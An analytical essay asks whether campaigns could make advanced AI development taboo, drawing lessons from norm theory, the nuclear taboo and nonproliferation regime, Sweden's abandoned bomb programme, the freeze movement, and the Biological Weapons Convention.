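# Can a social movement make AI development taboo? Lessons from past efforts to restrict technologies

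## What it means to make a technology taboo

A technology is taboo when people hardly consider building or using it, whatever they stand to gain. Human cloning is the usual example, and firing a nuclear weapon is another. A number of campaigners want developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to become taboo too. Some object only to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Others object to training any successor to today's frontier models, which are those at or near the highest current level of general capability.

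Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, cited human cloning as a precedent in an October 2025 interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said cloning could have made somebody a lot of money, but scientists and the public decided it was disgusting. Human cloning was stigmatized and then banned, and people don't encounter human clones today. "We can do it again," he concluded. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco carried a placard reading "AI is not inevitable", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). That November, hundreds of people marched through London behind the group Pause AI UK, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has predicted a moral backlash that could slow AI more than regulation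 would.

The best-known case for the opposite view is *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many other technologies build on and that ends up in every part of an economy, as electricity did. He argues that such technologies spread by default because people want them, so makers produce cheaper and better versions, which attract more buyers. According to Boston's summary, also titled *The Coming Wave*, he thinks rivalry between states, very large financial rewards and an open research culture also drive the spread of AI and synthetic biology. By his account, the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost three centuries, but both eventually gave way. In their review, Mitcham and Fuchs take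 him to mean that a society trying to restrict a new technology is fighting the tide, and they add that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

Suleyman still sees a case for trying to control technology. In his book, he defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment (reprinted in Rowe, 2025, *From the Page*). In December 2025 he went further and said that developers of future AI must be able to prove that they can contain it and stop its spread (The National, 2025). The book rules out the option Tegmark wants, which is not to build it.

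Suleyman's argument is open to doubt for two reasons. His precedents include fire, the wheel and writing, none of which needed a company with billions of dollars to spend, whereas a handful of such companies train the frontier models. He also counts a delay as a failure, even one of three hundred years, but a campaigner who wants time for safety research would gladly accept ten.

### Norms, stigma, taboos and bans

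*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998), the standard account in political science, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In other words, a norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should or should not do, backed by approval and disapproval. If everyone avoids a technology only because it costs too much, there is no norm against it. One way to detect a norm is to look for people justifying their behaviour. American officials explained why they felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do unless they recognised a norm against the mines.

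The same test gives a mixed result for AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, Suleyman has said that Microsoft will not go on developing a system that could "run away from us", and he called containment a red line. He seems to recognise a norm against uncontrollable machines. But companies announce new frontier models with pride, and nobody in the industry apologises for merely building one.

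Stigma is moral disgrace that attaches to a technology, or to the people and firms that work on it. People who break a norm suffer stigma, but it can also arise before anyone has agreed on a rule. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the benefit. Schneider's *A case for AI taboos* points to religious prohibitions on idols, some of which forbid all statues, even those nobody worships. These prohibitions are broader than the sin they guard against because people judge poorly when tempted. A taboo on AI development would presumably also rule out some harmless projects. Survey researchers look for taboo attitudes by asking people to assume that a technology proves safe and beneficial. They call opposition that persists under this assumption "consequence insensitivity".

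A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt that its makers intend to review, or to lift on stated conditions. A legal ban is a prohibition in a statute or treaty, with any penalties governments attach to it. Laws and social norms can differ. For example, millions of people copied music in violation of copyright law and felt no disgrace.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the best-known document of the AI campaign, calls for a moratorium by the definition above. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, gives the full text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says it is not even a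 moratorium "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who also signed, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Showing that the machine is safe would answer Russell's objection but might not answer Moore's, and only an objection like Moore's could become a taboo.

### Research, development, possession and use

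A norm against a technology can forbid research, development, possession or use. For AI, research means working out new methods, development means training a model, possession means having the trained model, and use means running it. A norm against one of these need not cover the others.

Disapproval of a technology can deter university researchers without stopping companies. In 2021, a Harvard team shelved a balloon test in northern Sweden after environmental groups and the Saami Council objected. The test was for solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth with reflective particles. The following year, a start-up called Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico.

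Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco march, targets AI development. It wants an international agreement to halt the training of larger and more capable models but would let people keep using existing ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. A norm against development alone can still be broad or narrow. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi reads the Statement on Superintelligence as not restricting ordinary AI. He notes that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own view the statement would hardly affect AI development in that time.

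The clearest example of a restriction on possession is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but leaves them free to do nuclear research and run reactors. Schneider's candidates for AI taboos are rules about use, such as not passing on a chatbot's raw output to a colleague and not giving bots human-sounding names. These rules would not restrict AI development even if everyone followed them.

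### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that something widely accepted is wrong. After experiencing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross, which persuaded commanders to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Norm entrepreneurs often have to behave badly by the standards of their day because they dispute those standards. Suffragettes broke windows and refused food, and Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes PauseAI's mission as creating a global constituency that can generate enough political will, which closely fits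 the first stage of a norm.

Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, it passes a tipping point and a cascade follows. Governments then adopt the norm because other governments have, and pressure at home matters much less. Women's suffrage spread this way. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, twenty states gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from their own suffrage movements. Some forty-eight did so in the next twenty years, including some without pressure at home. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few people today discuss whether slavery is useful. Professional training helps norms reach this stage because it teaches people such as doctors and soldiers what to value as well as what to do.

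Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. They call this a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that no theory explains why tipping happens or when to expect it. A later survey by Burai and Hofmann still finds too little theory about how the actors and mechanisms in such accounts affect one another. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A third of the world's governments could renounce frontier models with little effect on AI development if the United States and China were not among them.

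Many norms never reach a tipping point. A powerful temperance campaign shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from earlier work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, is that norms spread most easily when they require legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the causal chain from act to injury is short. The political scientist Richard Price disagrees that the nature of the harm determines whether a norm succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than some others, and that people's existing association of them with poison helped get them prohibited. If Keck and Sikkink are right, AI is a difficult case, because the causal chain from a training run to the extinction that campaigners fear is long and experts dispute most of its steps.

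### Conscience, reputation and law

Treaties and opinion polls restrain a technology only when they affect someone's decision, such as a minister's, a chief executive's or an engineer's. A norm can affect these decisions through conscience, reputation or law.

Leaders follow norms partly because they want to think well of themselves, and the prospect of guilt or shame restrains them even when nobody is watching. But conscience restrains only people who accept the norm. Those who believe they have a duty to build a technology can do so without guilt, and their conscience can even push them to build it. Tegmark told The World that the heads of AI companies tell him privately that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that they must build it themselves because only they can do so safely.

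Concern for their reputation can keep people from violating a taboo even if they would feel no guilt about it. Finnemore and Sikkink describe governments that conform in order to belong, and governments that fear being labeled a rogue state because the label reduces trust in them abroad and their legitimacy at home. Companies have to consider their reputation with recruits, customers and investors. But reputation only restrains violators if other people can see the violation and the violators care what those people think.

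Law sets penalties and defines what counts as a violation. Finnemore and Sikkink regard the written rules on chemical and biological weapons as essential to the near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. A binding treaty could also let AI companies and countries stop without losing to their rivals. According to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said at a San Francisco protest in November 2026 that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Even a mistaken belief that a law exists can deter people. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

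### What is copied when AI spreads

When Suleyman says that a technology spreads, he partly means that people copy it. In AI, they copy methods, models and skills. Once researchers have published a better way to train a model, nobody can withdraw it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers let anyone download this file, which makes the model open-weight. Others guard it, but a thief needs only one copy, which is presumably why Suleyman insists that future AI must be secure against hacking and leaks. Skills spread more slowly. Engineers learn things about large training runs that they never write down, and they take this knowledge with them when they change jobs.

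Unlike a trained model, chips and electricity cannot be copied. Engineers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier model takes so many operations to train that its developer needs large buildings full of specialised chips, all of which must be manufactured and powered. This makes the chips a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that a technology cannot do without. Even a stolen model needs chips to run, so copying weakens control without ending it. However, closely related chips render video game graphics, so a taboo on frontier training could hardly extend to the hardware in general.

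### Reading the history

The sawmills come from Maas's long list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and the Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The abandoned projects include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up; nuclear-powered aircraft; a Soviet forerunner of the internet called OGAS; and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build with some 670,000 times the force of the one at Hiroshima. Governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. The list also includes a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think", which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended in the early 1990s, moving the money to more applied computing.

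Maas argues that any such list is probably too short. People remember weapons that armies used, but few know of the ones that nobody built, some of which may have left no record. People also misread the cases they do know about, assuming that the abandoned technology was never viable and that governments would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. Forgetting some cases and misreading others both make restraint look rarer than it was. This is a good argument, but it cannot show how many cases are missing, and people surely forget campaigns that failed early just as easily.

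The motives on the list also vary widely. American drivers turned away from electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, and bureaucratic infighting held up India's nuclear weapons. Maas finds that treaties, international standing, public pressure or real concern about risk played a part in only a few cases. His list is therefore strong evidence that promising technologies don't always get built, but much weaker evidence that moral disapproval can stop one. Past restraint came more easily where a technology required long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, where a single institution owned the work, or where the public disliked it. In August 2022, Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike is the most likely to have changed since, because he was writing before the release of ChatGPT.

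Advocates also introduce bias by choosing cases that suit them. Tegmark cites cloning, while Suleyman cites the printing press. Even when a technology is successfully restricted, campaigners may have contributed little. Sweden formally gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968. Protesters opposed the programme, but it was also expensive and promised little deterrent value. Measuring a campaign's counterfactual effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what Sweden would have done without the protesters.

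Some of this difficulty goes away if one puts the same questions to every case, including those that an advocate would rather skip.

- What exactly did the norm forbid: research, development, possession or use?
- Who gave up what? A government that renounces a weapon its generals never wanted has paid very little, and its example says little about a company that would have to give up its main product.
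- Could anyone see a violation? Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping a rule, is far easier for a missile silo than for a file.
- What enforced the norm? It may have been conscience, reputation or law, or simply a material that few people could get.
- How long did it hold? A moratorium may need only a few years to serve its purpose, whereas a taboo has no end date.

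## Nuclear weapons: a norm against use, with controls on materials

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945. There was no norm against using them at first. Most American leaders saw the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of the air war, in which one firebombing raid on Tokyo had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. In a poll taken shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans said they approved of the atomic bombings.

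Many officials expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could "lay their hands upon them" (Tannenwald, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, 2005). The Eisenhower administration had already made it policy in October 1953 to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and over the next seven years all the armed services built them into their plans. NATO decided in December 1954 to meet a Soviet conventional attack with tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles campaigned in speeches and articles against what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and conventional arms.

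The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local conflicts, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had been. A year later Eisenhower told his advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. Neither man had come to think the weapons immoral, and Dulles still expected attitudes to change.

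### Where the taboo came from

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the belief that first use is wrong, not non-use itself. The prohibition covers every nuclear weapon, however small. This is surprising because the traditional military view is that a weapon is as moral as the purpose it serves, and a small nuclear bomb dropped on a warship at sea might kill fewer civilians than a conventional air raid.

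Part of her explanation is that early decisions set the bomb apart from other weapons. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bomb and gave it to a civilian commission instead. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union also had an interest in discrediting a weapon that the United States relied on more heavily. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it.

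The grassroots movement came later. It grew after the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, in large part because of fallout. Scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain held marches, bought newspaper advertisements and sailed boats into test zones. In the mid-1950s a majority of Americans began telling pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders considered such a policy.

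Tannenwald credits the movement with changing how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to poison. The movement also made the moral case against nuclear war and forced governments to defend policies they had previously settled among themselves. Western governments took it seriously enough to monitor peace groups and suppress information about radiation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused testing in 1958, and in 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, which was the first ban on testing any weapon.

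According to Keck and Sikkink, a norm spreads more easily when the causal chain between an act and its harm is short. Fallout supplied such a chain, because governments exploded bombs and children drank the contaminated milk. So some protesters were defending their own families' health rather than objecting to what the bomb would do to an enemy. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo depended not only on the movement but also on Soviet propaganda, the United Nations and, from the 1960s, a majority of non-aligned states in the General Assembly. She also thinks luck mattered, because the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

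Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made nuclear use harder to justify in the next. In the 1960s and 1970s governments wrote parts of the norm into agreements, though never a general ban on use. The United States accepted its first legal restriction in 1967, when it joined the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. The public also came to defend the distinction between nuclear and conventional arms. In 1977 and 1978 a revived antinuclear movement turned opinion against the neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and more radiation, largely because people feared it would make nuclear weapons seem usable. President Carter did not put the bomb into production.

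### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

The taboo is hard to observe when both sides have nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation would produce the same restraint. Tannenwald's earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), therefore looked at wars in which the United States did not have to fear retaliation.

During the Korean War the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage, and its troops were fighting a Chinese army that had no nuclear weapons. Truman recoiled from using atomic weapons there. Eisenhower's administration seriously considered it, and many of its members thought the weapons could stop the Chinese. But Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, summarise Tannenwald's finding that worries about the public reaction at home and abroad restrained Eisenhower. A few months after the armistice, Dulles told the National Security Council that they must "manage to remove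 the taboo from the use of these weapons". This is good evidence of the taboo because Dulles disliked it and had no motive to invent it.

In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but it never used a nuclear weapon, even though the enemy could not retaliate with one. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that if it had, the country would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations". Scientists who studied the question for the government warned that nuclear use would damage relations with allies, and that Japan might renounce its treaty obligations. Tannenwald writes that by the time Richard Nixon was president, he could bluff to Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them.

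Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. President George H. W. Bush decided before the fighting began that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, although his government let Saddam Hussein think otherwise. Tannenwald sees the language people used during that war as a sign of how far the norm had developed. People said that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons, so not using them had become part of being a civilised state.

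The military case for the bomb was weak in two of these wars, so a taboo may not be needed to explain why it wasn't used. The scientists who studied Vietnam found few good targets for nuclear weapons in the jungle. Colin Powell, the senior American officer in 1991, recalled that his staff had calculated how many small nuclear weapons it would take to seriously damage one Iraqi division in the desert, and that the high number confirmed his doubts about them. Korea is the better test because some of the decision-makers believed the bomb would work.

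### Deterrence, prudence or taboo

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Tannenwald accepts this explanation for the two superpowers after the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons became able to reach the United States. But it cannot explain non-use before then, why Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan. Nuclear arsenals also did not deter China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq from attacking the forces of nuclear states. These countries may have counted on the norm against use to protect them.

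She says that the history makes no sense without the taboo, but not that the taboo accounts for most of it. Rival explanations that involve no moral belief could therefore still account for much of it. Goddard and Larkin point out, for example, that a government that used nuclear weapons against a state without them might provoke that state's nuclear ally, or set a precedent that others later use against that government.

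T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, takes a position between the two in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He thinks leaders have followed a tradition, an informal rule weaker than a taboo, mainly because they feared for their country's reputation and did not want to set a precedent. Scott Sagan of Stanford also prefers the word "tradition", and attributes non-use to prudence. On this view, leaders do consider using nuclear weapons, but so far they have always judged that the drawbacks would be too great.

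Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt obliged not to use nuclear weapons. She also proposes distinguishing a taboo from a tradition by what happens after someone breaks it. A tradition tends to collapse, while people still hold to a taboo, as they did with child abuse after the many cases in the Catholic Church. Nobody has broken the nuclear taboo, so it hasn't been tested this way. She concedes that it is more fragile than most taboos, because any violation would be public and there are few states.

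Paul's and Tannenwald's accounts are closer than their labels suggest. Using the bomb can ruin a country's reputation only if others think it wrong. So even in Paul's account, moral disapproval restrains leaders, though it may be the disapproval of foreigners and voters rather than their own. Researchers can study whether these groups really disapprove.

### What the survey experiments found

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reported the first well-known experiment. Americans read invented news stories about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building an atomic bomb. The stories varied in how well nuclear and conventional weapons would destroy the laboratory. Support for a nuclear strike rose steeply, to a majority, when nuclear weapons offered a military advantage. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other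 states might follow against the United States or its allies. The paper concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and nothing resembling a taboo.

In 2017 Sagan and Valentino tried a harsher scenario, modelled on Hiroshima. In it, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran and has already destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities and air force, but Iran won't surrender. The president can continue the invasion, at the cost of many American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city and deliberately kill about 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60% of the American participants approved of dropping the bomb.

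In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Joshua Schwartz (2024) tested whether people are as tolerant of a nuclear strike by another country as of one by their own. He ran three experiments on Americans and one on Indians, with about 650 to 900 people in each, and varied which country carried out the strike. In three of the experiments, the scenario was a strike on an Islamic State bomb laboratory that unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The other experiment used the war in Iran. Participants rated their approval on a six-point scale, and the table gives the share who approved.

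| Respondents and target | Own country strikes | Ally or partner strikes | Another country strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, bomb laboratory | 53.8% | France 54.3% | Russia about 40%, Pakistan about 44% |
| Americans, Iranian city | 53.7% | Israel 48.9% | Not asked |
| Indians, bomb laboratory | 55.7% | United States 54.5% | Pakistan, significantly lower |
| Americans, bomb laboratory (second sample) | 62.9% | Not asked | Russia about 47% |

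Schwartz had registered a prediction that people would judge allies more harshly than their own government, but none of the gaps between a respondent's own country and its ally or partner was statistically significant. This matters for Paul's argument as well as Tannenwald's, since Dulles had warned that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies".

In the last experiment, 72.8% of the Americans who read about an American strike with conventional weapons approved of it, only ten percentage points more than among those who read about a nuclear strike. If there were a taboo in the strong sense, the difference would be far larger.

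Some of the results suggest a stronger norm. Only about 43% of participants thought that bombing the Iranian city was ethical. When Schwartz made participants choose, 40.1% preferred an American nuclear strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to bringing the soldiers home. The original scenarios left out withdrawal, which somebody would surely propose in a real crisis. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the 2017 study and, as Goddard and Larkin report, found that legal and ethical norms against targeting civilians significantly reduce support.

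In all these scenarios the enemy cannot retaliate, and answers to an online questionnaire are a weak guide to what people would support in a real war. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people consider nuclear use unthinkable. Millions of them would approve of it given a good enough reason, so their attitudes fail the test of consequence insensitivity.

### Leaders and the public

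Defenders of the taboo reply that leaders, not voters, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald has called the taboo "increasingly an elite phenomenon", and she set out to explain the restraint of presidents and their advisers. Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials played during the Cold War and found that some players avoided nuclear weapons partly because they feared the world's revulsion or a reputation as warmongers. Historians have found the same worry in documents on the Korean and Vietnam wars.

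This reply is fair, but it implies that the restraint may be fragile. In Tannenwald's own history, leaders held back largely because they believed the public would be appalled. If the public would not be appalled, the restraint depends partly on a mistake, and Schwartz notes that leaders might change their minds once they discover it. He also cites Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experiments run on both leaders and the public. In over 98% of them, a change to the scenario moved both groups in the same direction. This makes it less likely that leaders' moral views differ from the public's, though it doesn't establish that leaders approve of nuclear strikes as often as voters do.

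Opinion may also have shifted since the taboo formed. The fallout scares were sixty years ago, and few Hiroshima survivors are still alive. Yet Americans' approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 86% to slightly above half by 1994. People can evidently grow more uneasy about a past use of the bomb and still approve of a hypothetical one.

### Stopping the weapons from spreading

A government can obey the norm against using nuclear weapons and still build a thousand of them. Other arrangements, which depend much less on revulsion, have kept the number of nuclear states at nine.

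Controls on nuclear weapons start with fissile materials, because a bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are the chokepoint: the basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but the materials are still hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and raising that share to about 90% takes an industrial plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

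The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which some writers would like to copy for AI, builds on this scarcity. It came into force in 1970 and recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear states. These five promised to pursue disarmament. The other members may run reactors but not acquire weapons, and they must open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

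Each government tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. The agency's inspectors compare this declaration with plant records, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which they put at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. If the figures don't match, the agency can refer the country to the United Nations Security Council. At first the inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq took advantage of this to run a secret programme that was discovered after the 1991 war. In 1997 the agency drew up a stricter agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

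Inspections would not be enough for a country that feared its neighbours. Many states that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had an American promise of protection. That promise removed much of their reason for having a bomb, and the threat of losing American protection discouraged them from trying to build one. Schwartz mentions the American effort that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

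These measures support one another. Because the material is hard to make, there are few enough plants to inspect. Inspections reassure each government that its neighbours aren't cheating, and an ally's guarantee protects it if the inspectors miss something. Tannenwald adds that the slow spread of the weapons gave the taboo time to become established. The controls on materials and the norm against use have therefore helped each other.

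The system has sometimes failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs outside it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that were subject to inspection, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. But four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a small number, given that some thirty governments at least considered a programme.

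### Why Sweden gave up its bomb

Most of those governments stopped because a bomb looked expensive, would annoy an ally or added little to their security, and often for all three reasons. Sweden shows how such reasons combine with protest. It was rich and technically advanced, had its own uranium and belonged to no alliance. Tannenwald lists it among the countries that once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons simply because they were the latest military technology.

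Swedish military researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of the armed forces publicly asked for them. Engineers planned heavy-water reactors that could run on Swedish uranium and produce plutonium as well as power. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first inclined to agree with the military.

The women's federation of Sweden's governing Social Democrats came out against the bomb in 1956, the foreign minister opposed it, and in 1958 writers and other public figures founded a campaign group against it. Prime Minister Tage Erlander did not want to split his party, so he postponed the decision. From 1958 the government officially allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack, but the scientists interpreted this broadly and continued some work that was useful for a weapon.

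The delay was decisive because the case for the bomb got weaker every year. Officers realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. The United States offered cheap reactor fuel if Sweden used it only for peaceful purposes, which undercut the plan to make plutonium at home. Strategists came to doubt that a few Swedish bombs would deter the Soviet Union and feared that they might attract an attack. Sweden had no formal guarantee from the United States, but its armed forces had quietly prepared to receive Western help in a war. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

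Protest probably mattered most between 1956 and 1960, when a Swedish bomb still had powerful supporters and a quick decision might have gone their way. Opponents only had to make the decision awkward enough to postpone, not persuade the whole country that the bomb was immoral. After that, cost and strategy were the main reasons Sweden decided against it. By 1968, when Sweden was giving up the bomb, it had never built one and its own officers no longer much wanted one.

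### The freeze campaign and the arsenals in 2026

The closest nuclear precedent for a campaign against AI development is the American freeze movement of the early 1980s, because it opposed building the weapons rather than using them. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted its demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York in support of disarmament. Voters approved freeze resolutions in most of the states that put one on the ballot that year, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a version. Millions of Europeans marched against new American missiles at about the same time.

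The protesters had asked for a halt to production, but neither superpower stopped. Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze and won re-election easily in 1984. Tannenwald nevertheless thinks that the protests helped to bring his administration back to arms control talks, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the protests.

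Much of that arms control has since lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time since the early 1970s, no agreement caps the two largest arsenals. Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats since 2022 to discourage Western governments from helping Ukraine, and in 2024 he widened the circumstances in which Russia says it may use nuclear weapons. He has not used one, even when his army was retreating. This could be evidence of a taboo, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, or of deterrence, since some of its backers do.

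Tannenwald thought that repeated threats, among other things, could weaken the taboo. She also worried about small, accurate warheads that blur the line between nuclear and conventional arms. Goddard and Larkin explain why these divide opinion. People who object to nuclear weapons because they kill huge numbers of civilians have no such objection to a warhead that is said to spare most of them, while people who object to nuclear weapons as such still oppose it.

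States without nuclear weapons have tried to extend the norm to cover possession as well as use. In 2017, after a campaign by a worldwide network of activists, 122 of them backed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws both. The treaty took effect in 2021 and more than seventy states have joined, but it binds only its members, and none of them has nuclear weapons. The nuclear states are the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. The norm against possession has not reached a tipping point, even though more than a third of the world's governments have adopted it.

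Nearly all nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, according to Goddard and Larkin, and China's is growing fast. Tannenwald sees no contradiction between this and the taboo. Their governments say they keep the weapons to prevent war rather than to fight one, and she argues that the taboo made this policy more stable by giving both superpowers reason to expect restraint. The taboo may also have made the public more willing to tolerate the arsenals, because people have less reason to protest against the production of weapons they feel sure nobody will use.

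## Biological weapons: a near-universal ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, acquire or keep weapons that spread disease or toxins (poisons made by living things). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025) reports 189 member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The BWC therefore has the critical states that the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons lacks, but it has no inspectors. The Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva that arranges meetings and collects reports, is meant to have a staff of four.

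The convention restricts purposes more than objects. Members may study dangerous germs, and keep small amounts of them, to make vaccines or prepare defences, so whether a vial is legal depends on what its holders intend to do with it.

### Poison, disease and the Geneva Protocol

Revulsion at these weapons is much older than the science behind them. In *Science and Prohibited Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross traces it to Greek and Roman customs forbidding poison and to an Indian prohibition of about 500 BC. Most people find chemical and biological weapons more abhorrent than fire, which kills just as terribly. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (2016) looks for the reason in Western literature and concludes that the modern norm builds on an older taboo against poison, widely accepted in military manuals as a matter of soldierly conduct. This supports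 Richard Price's view that people abhor these weapons more for their association with poison than for the amount of suffering they cause.

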